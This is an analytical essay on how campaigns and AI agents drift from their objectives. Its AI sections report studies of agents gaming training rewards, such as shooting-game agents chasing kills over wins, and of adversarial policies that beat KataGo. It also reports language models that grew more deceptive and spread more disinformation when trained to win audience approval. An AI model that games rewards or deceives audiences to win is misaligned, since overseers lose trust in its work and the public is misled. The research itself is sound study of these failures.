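A campaign can fail because its leaders misjudged how to achieve their objective, or because they never settled on an objective that the strikes could serve. The public record looks much the same in both cases, with thousands of targets hit and no settlement, but internal documents could help distinguish them.

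| Evidence | Signs of a wrong causal theory | Signs of an unsettled objective |
|---|---|---|
| War plan from before 28 February | A definite end state, with predictions of how the strikes would produce it | A list of weapons and factories to destroy, with no agreed end state |
| Pre-war discussions of Hormuz | Leaders thought Iran would not close the strait, or that bombing would quickly reopen it | Leaders had not decided how important an open strait was |
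| Changes to the target list | Planners switched targets when expected effects failed to appear | Planners had to keep finding new purposes for similar strikes |

The public evidence so far suggests some of both. Rejecting the warning about Hormuz looks like a causal mistake, unless political leaders understood the danger and accepted it. The changing statements about regime change and surrender suggest that those leaders had not agreed on an objective. The missing causal mechanism Joshi describes is compatible with either explanation, since planners also can't connect targets to an unsettled war aim.

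Records of what planners expected from individual strikes would be especially useful. Maven's operators could add something like Deptula's "effects" column, recording for each group of targets what they expected the enemy to do and by when. They could then compare those forecasts with events while there was still time to change the plan.

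## Do AI agents drift when opponents and people adapt?

Drift is easier to detect in AI agents than in wars because researchers can run the same contest a thousand times and record both the intermediate measures and the result. Each war happens only once, and historians often have to guess what its planners expected. However, the opponents or customers in many of the AI experiments follow fixed rules, so the agents face only part of what a real adversary or public could do.

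### A shooting game that the best shooters lost

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built at the video game company Electronic Arts. Two teams of two fight over a zone in an arena. A team wins by holding the zone for a total of eight seconds, and it loses half its progress whenever one of its members dies. If neither team has won after a minute, the match is a draw.

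The researchers compared three AI teams. In the end-to-end team, a single neural network learned every part of the game by reinforcement learning. In the second team, a language model chose twice a second whether each player should head for the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat to recover health. Separately trained networks carried out its choices. The third team followed handwritten rules. Each pair of AI teams played 1,000 matches, and each AI team played 90 matches against people.

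| AI team | Kills per death | Wins against end-to-end team | Wins against language model team | Wins against rule-based team | Wins against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 2.07 | – | 19.2% | 16.8% | 1.1% |
| Language model | 0.90 | 67.0% | – | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| Handwritten rules | 0.41 | 72.2% | 51.5% | – | 13.3% |

The end-to-end team had the most kills per death but won least often against every kind of opponent. It won only one of 90 matches against people. One player complained that its agents "prioritized sniping me before ever pushing to the objective".

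The training reward probably encouraged this. An end-to-end agent earned 3 points for each kill and 10 for winning the match, so four kills were worth more than a victory. In a typical match, it also dealt 240 damage, which earned another 12 points, about twice what it lost for the damage it took. The language model team's fighting skill was trained with the same 3 points per kill, but the language model decided when to fight, and its instructions stated the real objective.

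The teams also differed in ways other than the reward. The end-to-end agents saw only what was around them, while the language model and the rules could use information about the whole game. The end-to-end agents also coordinated poorly, and they finished their training against a simple scripted team that never retreated. Any of these handicaps could have made them lose matches.

None of the AI teams could learn during a match, so only the games against people involved opponents who adapted freely. The rule-based team did slightly better than the language model team when the two met, but against people it won only about half as often. Several players noticed its habits, such as retreating to heal whenever its health fell to a certain level. They may have learned to exploit those habits, but confirming this would require comparing the players' first and last matches.

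### Longer strategy games

Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, use the term "strategic drift" for a series of local decisions that don't add up to a coherent strategy. They studied it in StarCraft II, where players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other over thousands of steps. Their agent combined a language model with a memory of earlier winning games.

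With GPT-4o-mini as its language model, the agent won 67.5% of 40 games against the game's built-in opponents at difficulty level 5, and 30% at level 6. Its population score, which measures how fully it used its permitted population, fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. This score describes only the agent's own side, so it can stay high while a stronger opponent is winning. When Wu and Hu removed the part of the agent that connected its memories with the current situation, the population score at level 6 was still 0.75, but the win rate fell to 12.5%.

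Chance could explain the difference in that last comparison, 12 wins against 5. The built-in opponents also follow preset styles, such as an early rush, and do not learn from one game to the next. Wu and Hu used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are far behind current ones. The study shows that an agent's resource measures can be a poor guide to whether it will win, but it provides little evidence about adaptation.

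In *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language model agents play a Civilization-style game and must divide one budget among research, cities, diplomacy, the army and other needs. The researchers stopped each game after 150 turns and recorded the score. Their full agent reviewed its progress and set new short-term goals every six turns or when an emergency arose.

| Average at the end of the game | With regular goals | Without them |
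|---|---|---|
| Final score | 60.7 | 45.1 |
| Military strength | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| Technologies | 13.4 | 5.9 |
| Buildings | 16.3 | 5.9 |

Without the regular goals, the agent abandoned research halfway and switched production before buildings were finished, but it still reacted to nearby threats. The researchers played only ten games with each version, and military strength varied so much that its rise could easily be due to chance. The fall in the final score is less likely to be due to chance.

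### Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The best programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. Amateurs could beat these opponents, yet the best one won 97% of its games against KataGo.

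The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes an attacker that builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps rating its position as good until it is too late. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several top programs by hand.

KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself and was rewarded for winning. Go is therefore better evidence than the shooting game that an opponent can cause drift even when the agent has the right objective. Those who blame the measures could reply that KataGo's estimate of its position is a proxy, and that the attackers found positions where that estimate is wrong. Both descriptions fit, but the failure became common only after an opponent searched for it.

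KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker further, it won 92% of games, and this extra training took 8% of the computing used for the defence.

The researchers then alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the newest attacker won 42% of games even when the defender searched very deeply before each move. A third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it.

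The experiments favour the attackers, who could play as many games as they needed against a fixed copy of the program. Enemies of an air force or a foreign cabinet don't get that kind of practice. However, a company that sells access to an AI model may give attackers nearly the same opportunity, because customers can test the same version repeatedly.

Agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter have a similar weakness. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents rated highest in matches against other agents still lost fairly consistently to people who played defensively and used well-timed low kicks.

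### Revising a strategy when its assumptions fail

A fixed copy of KataGo can't learn from a defeat, but a language model agent can notice a failure and try another approach. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models do this. They took computer tasks that an agent had already solved, found an assumption behind the solution, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, they might make the folder where the agent planned to save its results read-only. The task stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change.

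On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53%. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but much worse on the changed ones.

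When Singh and colleagues announced the change in the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost success on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and respond to it during the task, rather than from the changed tasks being harder.

Models that recognised the change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

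Each change happened once, and no opponent was trying to counter what the agent did next. GPT-5.5 also helped create the tests, and the researchers kept only changes that it had overcome at least once, which may have raised its score. A government under attack would be a harder test, because it could respond again after the agent revised its plan.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, 20 people with different biographies who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons.

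The models had instructions to be truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after the models trained on both choices and reasons.

| Type of message | What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
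| Campaign statements | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media posts | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten cases, but mostly by small amounts. Disinformation from Qwen rose by 188.6%, the study's most striking figure, but this was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The trained Qwen's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, which is also a modest gain. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

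El and Zou's summary also makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14% rise in deception, but the figures come from different training methods. For elections, it combines one model's gain with the other's harms. More deception did not always come with more success, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

The trained Llama made more sales but also slightly more false claims. This counts as drift if the seller wants honest advertising as well as sales, as the instructions implied, but not if the seller cares only about this week's sales.

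The simulated customers never learned from being misled. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer could return the case and distrust the next advertisement. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But these people were judging the pitches on first reading, and it would take a longer study to find out whether the advantage lasts once customers have received the goods.

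### A market that selects cheap agents

An agent can also drift without training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions solved hard arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Agents that ran out of money left the market, and new agents replaced them, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions.

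In one market, each agent started with 1,000 units. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote cost 1 unit. Agents that worked through the problem went bankrupt, leaving those that guessed, so over the 25 rounds average use fell from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. An agent that used 309 tokens a round would go bankrupt in round 5, while one that used 160 would last until round 17.

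In another market, where tokens were free and each wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The researchers also replaced agents at random, without any payments, to check whether rewriting the instructions was enough to lower accuracy. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, possibly by chance, so rewriting alone was not enough to lower it.

The agents received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so none of them was deliberately gaming it. A principal who examined each agent for cheating would have found none. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew writing out the steps makes language models more accurate. The market also had no customers who could refuse to pay for wrong answers. Real buyers would probably leave long before accuracy fell to 10%, at least for work they could check.

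### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that the company had turned this goal into a score, in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30.

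Publishers and political parties soon noticed what the new system rewarded. Angry arguments produce long comments, so they could earn more points than friendly posts that only drew likes. The head of the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing unusually well. According to one of the leaked documents, a political party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

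In the Facebook case, publishers responded to the rule by changing what they wrote, a kind of adaptation that El and Zou's fixed audience leaves out. But the case is a weaker measurement of the rule's effect, because Facebook had no comparison group under the old rule and politics was becoming angrier in many countries anyway. Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, since users had been commenting and posting less. If reviving that activity was the real objective, more comments of any kind would have counted as progress.

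### Where strong models did well

Some recent models cope well with opponents who respond to their moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. Some bots usually followed a simple habit, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and countered the move they predicted.

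A player who chooses at random can't be exploited in this game, but wins only a third of the rounds. To do better, the player has to work out the bot's habits without becoming predictable. The strongest models won more often than people had against the same bots in an earlier study, and could beat more complex bots. The researchers fitted small programs to the recorded moves and concluded that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked their opponents in more detail than people did.

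This is a counterexample to the idea that AI agents generally fail against opponents who respond, but the test is about as favourable as an agent could have. Points measure the whole objective, and the agent sees the result of every move immediately. The bots adapt only in what Davis would call a preprogrammed way. They can't change the rules, bring in allies or pretend to lose for 100 rounds.

GPT-5.5 also held up fairly well on another of the task sets used by Singh and colleagues, with its success rate falling only from 89% to 80%. In the market that charged for wrong answers, the agents became much more accurate even though no one told them what the market rewarded.

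### The conditions for drift

Four conditions recur in these experiments, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Most direct evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the objective goes unmeasured | The simulated markets | Strong, but from a very simple task |
| Others respond faster than the agent can | The attacks on Go programs | Fairly strong |
| The agent optimises an incomplete measure hard | Training against fixed measures | Strong in fixed environments, weaker in adaptive ones |
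| The causal chain is long | The Civilization-style game | Weak |

The markets provide the clearest comparison for unmeasured objectives, because the same kind of agent ended up at 94% or 10% accuracy depending on what the market charged for. Charging for mistakes as well as tokens may favour accuracy only above a certain fine. On the two markets' average figures, an accurate agent would use 443 tokens and be wrong 6% of the time, while one that guesses would use 160 tokens and be wrong 90% of the time. The accurate agent would be charged less overall only if the fine for a mistake exceeded the charge for about 337 tokens. With a smaller fine, the market would still favour agents that guess, even though it charged for mistakes.

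The **speed of the response** mattered in Go. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, the side that had trained most recently usually won. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing, as the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. The program's main problem was that it could not learn while a new attacker was practising against it. No experiment here varied only the speed of the response.

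Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analyse what happens if the other side answers every move at once. Two agents take turns adjusting a shared answer, each towards its own target. If the targets differ by D and the agents pull with strengths a and b, the first agent ends up at a distance of

D × b ÷ (a + b)

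from its target, provided that each step is small. Suppose a buyer's agent wants a price of £10 and a seller's agent wants £20. If they pull equally hard, the price settles near £15. If the seller's agent pulls three times as hard, it settles near £17.50. The buyer's agent still lowers the price on every turn, so a record of its own moves would show nothing but success. The model is far simpler than a real negotiation, although the researchers got similar results with GPT-5-mini on simple numerical tasks.

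The best evidence on **optimisation pressure** comes from fixed environments, where training harder on a proxy first improves the true result and then makes it worse. The evidence from competitive settings is mixed. El and Zou's more effective training method did not consistently produce more harmful messages. Training made Llama's campaign statements less truthful but reduced the disinformation in its social media posts. In Go, searching harder protected the defender. One new attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but 4% when the defender examined 4,096. Searching harder seems dangerous mainly when the score leaves out part of the objective.

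The **length of the causal chain** has the weakest support, even though it is central to the critics' case against effects-based operations. The agent in the Civilization-style game did worse without regular goals, but the researchers did not compare long games with short ones. The number of moves is also a poor measure of a chain's length. Each of the 300 rounds in a game of rock-paper-scissors is decided on its own, whereas an early mistake in Go can decide the whole game.

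## Do people plan better with stated intent and revision?

The main alternatives to effects-based operations (EBO) all allow a plan to change once an opponent responds, but they differ in who changes it and what prompts the change. The idea of adapting plans remains popular with the U.S. Army. The foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), from the Army War College, predicts that armies will gain an advantage from systems that expose uncertainty and adapt better than the enemy, rather than from faster computation. Officers mostly adopted the alternatives to EBO because they found the arguments convincing or the tools useful, but the best comparative evidence comes from foreign aid.

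### Mission orders

Mission orders leave the method to the subordinate. In Van Riper's example, a commander who knows the reason for seizing a bridge can also watch for a nearby ford. To make the purpose clearer, the order usually includes the intent, a short description of the situation that should exist at the end.

To be useful, a stated intent must be specific enough to rule out some actions. If an air force commander told a squadron only to "put pressure on the government", the squadron could justify almost any strike. If the squadron also knew that the purpose was mediation, it would have a reason not to bomb the telephone exchange that the mediators use.

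Supporters of commander's intent usually argue from famous victories. Irion and Callison (2020), in *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, credit Admiral Nelson's defeat of the French and Spanish at Trafalgar in 1805 to his trust in commander's intent and his break with the standard British tactic of fighting in a single line under central control. But Nelson's crews were also better trained than their opponents, and one victory can't show how much each advantage mattered. A fair test would include battles lost because subordinates used their freedom badly.

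### Design and reframing

Planners who use design begin by asking what the problem is, and ask again as the situation changes. In the blackout example, they might first decide that the government has too little reason to negotiate, which suggests more bombing. If the ministers still refuse to talk, the planners might reframe the problem as the ministers' fear of losing office. It would then make little sense to bomb more, and more sense to guarantee the ministers' safety.

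The American version grew out of systemic operational design, which the U.S. Army adopted from Israel as a counter to EBO. Gregor, in *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations*, writes that its proponents were "hard pressed to show its successes". Critics also blamed the doctrine Israel used in the 2006 Lebanon war, which drew on both design and EBO. Gregor also objects that design encourages every level of command to define the problem for itself. If one headquarters treats piracy off Somalia as a crime problem and another treats it as a symptom of a failing economy, they will collect different facts and struggle to agree on whether anything has worked.

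In *More Than Just Plan, Prepare, Execute, and Assess*, Papanastasiou (2009) judged design superior to the effects-based approach in complex environments. He was then a student at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, whose first director had championed the Army's study of design. He compared the ideas behind the two methods, not the results of campaigns planned with each, so his conclusion is better evidence of which method officers preferred than of which worked better.

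### Testing a plan against many futures

Davis proposed exploratory analysis as an alternative to a single best estimate. Analysts take a simple model with a few uncertain quantities, vary them all across their plausible ranges, and map where a plan succeeds or fails. They use detailed simulations and war games to check the parts that matter most. They report best and worst cases at limits of roughly 90%, which they set using their own judgment.

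Davis applies this to aircraft trying to stop an invading armoured force. In standard models, the invaders keep advancing until they suffer enormous losses. Davis treats the point at which they give up as uncertain, and finds that concentrating attacks on the leading vehicles is unlikely to do worse than the usual strategy and might stop the invasion much sooner. Landing ground troops in the invaders' path could also help, but in the worst case the invaders would overrun them, so Davis would first look for ways to reduce that danger, such as defending a line further back.

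A plan that looks best under the most likely forecast can be a poor choice overall. Suppose planners score two plans for each way the government might respond, from 0 (no progress) to 100 (a lasting settlement).

| Government's response | Blackout alone | Smaller blackout with a guarantee of the leaders' safety |
|---|---|---|
| Does little | 80 | 60 |
| Buys generators | 25 | 55 |
| Unites the public against the attacker | 5 | 45 |

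If the planners think the government will probably do little, and plan only for that, they will choose the blackout alone. But if they give that response a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, the blackout alone scores 47.5 on average and the plan with a guarantee scores 55. If the other two responses are equally likely, the blackout alone has the better average only when the planners are more than about 64% sure that the government will do little.

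Planners who can't agree on probabilities can compare regrets instead. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for a given response. The largest regret for the blackout alone is 40, which occurs when the public unites. The largest for the plan with a guarantee is 20, which occurs when the government does little.

This result depends on which responses the planners list. Suppose they add a fourth, in which the leaders take the guarantee as a sign of weakness, much as Aideed took American restraint in Somalia. If the blackout alone would score 60 in that case and the plan with a guarantee only 10, the largest regret for the plan with a guarantee rises to 50, and the blackout alone becomes the safer choice. Commanders may also have good reason to take risks. Davis notes that Eisenhower sent airborne troops into extreme danger during the Normandy invasion because capturing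 the bridges could have kept German reserves away from the beaches.

Robust decision making uses computers to do this on a larger scale. Analysts test a plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions and search for the conditions under which it does badly. They then change the plan and test it again. For the campaign against the grid, they might find that the blackout nearly always fails if the government can restore a third of the city's power within two weeks. The planners would then know to find out, before the first strike, how quickly the government could restore power. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using the method to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Studies like this show how a policy performs in simulated futures, but they don't show that governments using the method get better results than governments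 that don't.

### Naming the assumptions

Assumption-based planning looks for what could make an existing plan fail. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed the method at RAND for the U.S. Army, and *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) divides it into five steps.

| Step | Example from the campaign against the grid |
|---|---|
| Identify the important assumptions | The city will stay dark |
| Ask how they could fail within the planning period | An ally could send generators within a month |
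| Choose signposts, which are signs that an assumption is failing | More than a fifth of the city is lit at night |
| Take shaping actions to influence whether it fails | Persuade the ally not to send generators |
| Take hedging actions to prepare in case it fails | Draft a guarantee of the leaders' safety now |

An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly should it prove false. The hardest assumptions to find are the ones nobody noticed making. In a later book with the same title, Dewar describes someone who plans a dinner at a seafood restaurant without asking whether the guest eats fish. Showing outsiders a written list of assumptions helps because they may immediately see what is missing.

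An opponent can also manipulate a signpost. The government might run its ministries on generators but leave the streets dark to make the attacker believe the blackout is working. Dewar and colleagues therefore want signposts that are unambiguous and aren't the product of deception.

Accidental false alarms are a problem too. If the night-time pictures had a 10% chance each week of wrongly suggesting that the lights were back, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten weeks would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Planners who changed course at the first alarm would probably abandon a plan that was working. Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a mistake to about 8%, but it would delay their response to a real failure by at least a week.

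Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method works, and that following one plan over time would not prove it either without a competing plan to compare it with. They relied instead on whether planners found the method useful, and reported that planners in the Army's doctrine and personnel communities had used it.

Dewar's best example is a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning seemed surprised to hear this but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one. The method found a hidden assumption, but Dewar does not show that it reduced the company's losses. Finding an assumption also doesn't help if leaders ignore the warning, as American political leaders reportedly did when told that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz.

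### The evidence from aid projects

*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018) provides the strongest comparison of tight control with local discretion. Honig collected ratings of 9,312 aid projects by nine agencies, converting them to a six-point scale where necessary. The ratings were meant to reflect each project's relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact. He used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

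A rating of 4 may not mean the same thing at two agencies, so Honig compared each agency's projects in stable countries with its own projects in fragile ones. All the agencies did worse in fragile countries, but ratings fell less at agencies with more discretion. His model predicts that moving from a country as stable as Armenia to one as fragile as Nigeria would lower ratings by more than half a point at the agency with the least discretion in the sample and by about 0.06 at the agency with the most. Half a point is a little under half of the standard deviation of all the ratings.

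The results for individual agencies are less consistent. The table shows how far ratings fell, in standard deviations, for the same ten-point increase in fragility.

| Agency | Discretion score | Projects | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | 586 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund | 0.59 | 538 | 0.47 |
| World Bank | 0.61 | 3,531 | 0.37 |
| GiZ (Germany) | 0.67 | 108 | 0.53 |
| KfW (Germany) | 0.67 | 1,052 | 0.33 |
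| JICA (Japan) | 0.67 | 672 | 0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 0.67 | 999 | 0.67 |
| IFAD (United Nations) | 0.68 | 31 | 0.18 |
| DFID (United Kingdom) | 0.80 | 1,795 | 0.02 |

Much of the correlation between discretion and how well ratings held up comes from DFID, Britain's former aid department. The correlation is about 0.42 across all nine agencies but about −0.10 without DFID, and giving more weight to agencies with more projects does not restore it. DFID may have done well in fragile countries because it trusted its field staff, but it also differed from the other agencies in its budget, its political support and the people it hired.

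The discretion score is also indirect. It combines how predictable an agency's aid was, how free that aid was from rules about buying from the donor country, and how far the agency relied on the recipient government's own systems. None of these measures what a field officer may decide, so Honig asked aid experts directly how much field offices could decide. The 28 usable replies agreed fairly well with the score (a correlation of 0.73).

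The ratings came from the agencies or from evaluators they hired, which is another possible problem. Honig found the same pattern after accounting for who did the evaluation. He also read the files of about a dozen World Bank projects without knowing the Bank's ratings, and his own ratings were never more than a point away. A more serious problem is that the sample includes none of the ten agencies with the lowest discretion scores, among them USAID, the American aid agency.

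Honig studied USAID through interviews instead. In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID both tried to improve how South African towns were run. USAID at first sent trainers for sessions of up to a day and counted attendees. DFID placed advisers in the towns for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals. USAID's staff met their targets, but even some people who worked on the project doubted that the training had helped. DFID's project had limited success, but its advisers changed how some towns worked. The comparison shows how counting attendance can hide failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discretion, because an adviser who stays for two years would probably achieve more than a one-day course under any reporting system.

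Discretion can also hide failure. An adviser who reports slow progress that no outsider can measure may be right, or may be covering up two wasted years. IGC's *Choices, choices* objects that Honig's argument assumes motivated staff, and suggests hiring better people. Honig agrees that staff may misuse their freedom or make mistakes, and thinks tight control can work better where conditions are predictable and the targets match the goal. In *Actually Navigating by Judgment*, Honig calls for a very different way of measuring success and holding staff to account where the current one does not work.

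Some supporting evidence comes from research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, cited by Honig, on firms in 11 developed countries during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. In the industries hit hardest, firms that gave more control to local plant managers did better than centralised ones. This is probably the closest available parallel to a test of mission orders, because conditions were changing quickly and local managers knew things that headquarters did not. The parallel is limited because firms don't usually have an enemy trying to mislead their managers.

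### Who should judge progress?

Even if local commanders choose the actions, headquarters needs some way to tell whether a campaign is working. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a RAND study, Connable (2012) examined how American and allied forces judged this in Vietnam and Afghanistan. He found that the unpredictability of counterinsurgency undermined assessments that a central staff compiled from numbers.

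Suppose attacks fall from 20 a month to 5 in each of two districts. The police may have regained control of one district, while in the other the insurgents may have won and no longer need to fight. A central staff would add up the attacks, report a 75% improvement, and miss this difference. Connable proposes contextual assessment, in which commanders explain what the figures mean locally and higher headquarters keep those explanations instead of merging everything into one score.

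Connable's cases are good evidence that numbers added up centrally can mislead. They are weaker evidence for his remedy, contextual assessment, because neither war included a trial in which some regions used it and others did not. Munson (2012), introducing the study in Small Wars Journal, notes that the international force in Afghanistan revamped its assessment process after Connable finished writing, but that doesn't show that the new process gives better answers.

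Analysts at CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, recommend an "evolutionary" approach to choosing measures, because an adaptable enemy changes which ones matter. This makes sense when insurgents switch from ambushes to roadside bombs. But a commander who can replace measures can also drop those that show poor results. One safeguard would be to report the old measure alongside the new one for a few months and give a written reason for the change.

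Judgement without any agreed measures is also hard to check. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked for more troops in Afghanistan, citing a team's assessment as well as his own experience and core beliefs. His report also said that his command still had to develop effective ways to measure the effects of its strategy. Gregor asks how McChrystal could then know that the existing strategy was failing or that his own would work.

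### Is this effects-based planning with more revision?

Supporters of EBO can reply that they never wanted a fixed plan. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Adversary System Behavior in 4th Generation Warfare*, Young (2005), an Air Force major, imagines a country that has put troops on a disputed island. Planners who want lasting peace might aim for the effect "the country opens talks with its rival". But if negotiating makes the country's leader look weak, talks could destabilise both the government and the region. Young therefore wants planners to treat the link between effects and objectives as something to learn, and to look at the problem from several points of view. He calls this reframing, as the Army's supporters of design do.

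Gregor goes further and denies that design is an alternative to EBO, since planners who reframe a problem still choose new actions for the effects they expect. He also cites Colonel Tomislav Ruby, who argued that planners developed EBO partly because older campaign plans included no check on whether tactical successes were producing strategic effects.

The reply is largely right about the procedures, but what planners are willing to revise also matters. A staff could change its list of target substations every morning without ever questioning whether blackouts will bring the government to talks, and its plan would still drift from its objective. A staff that redefined the whole problem every week might never leave a plan in place long enough to learn whether it worked.

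Wildlife managers have a more disciplined method, called adaptive management. Since 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used competing models of the mallard population to set duck-hunting rules. Each year it compares their forecasts with a new count of the birds and gives more weight to the most accurate models.

Military planners could do something similar with competing theories of the enemy. Suppose they are 70% confident that public suffering will bring the ministers to talks, and 30% confident that only a guarantee of safety will. The first theory gives a 60% chance that the ministers will contact mediators in any two weeks of the blackout, and the second gives a 20% chance. If two weeks pass without contact, confidence in the first theory should fall to

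(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.54.

After two more weeks of silence, it should fall to 0.37, and the planners would have good reason to try the guarantee. Unlike ducks, a cabinet may try to mislead the people observing it.

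## Can an AI agent's subgoals be kept tied to the objective?

Human planners can question a plan once it is under way. Developers of AI agents can also intervene earlier, by changing what the agent learns to pursue. Some design subgoal rewards that can't distort the objective, or train the agent on final results against many kinds of opponent. Others have the agent plan with a model of how people behave, or reward its steps for how promising they look instead of for their results. Developers can also prepare the agent for the worst way its proxy for the objective could be wrong.

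### Rewards that cancel out

Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong in simple ways. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

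Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

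Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a customer, and its developer wants to encourage it to pass a checkpoint on the way. The depot has a potential of 0, the checkpoint 5 and a side street 2. The table compares a plain bonus with potential-based shaping when the robot drives in a loop, with γ = 1.

| Move | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to checkpoint | +5 | +5 |
| Checkpoint to side street | 0 | −3 |
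| Side street to depot | 0 | −2 |
| Whole lap | +5 | 0 |

Ten laps would earn the robot 50 points from the plain bonus. If the delivery is worth only 20, the robot can score more by circling than by delivering. With potential-based rewards, the laps would add no points to its total.

The same cancellation happens on every route because the robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run, the extra rewards always add up to −Φ(start). Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This also works when γ is below 1, but if runs can end, the developer must set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the robot could gain by stopping somewhere that looks promising. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can make a worse policy look best unless the developer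 knows more about the task.

Giving the checkpoint bonus only once would stop the laps, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. If the robot loses 3 points for the extra driving needed to pass the checkpoint, a 5-point bonus makes the detour worthwhile even when the direct road is better for the customer.

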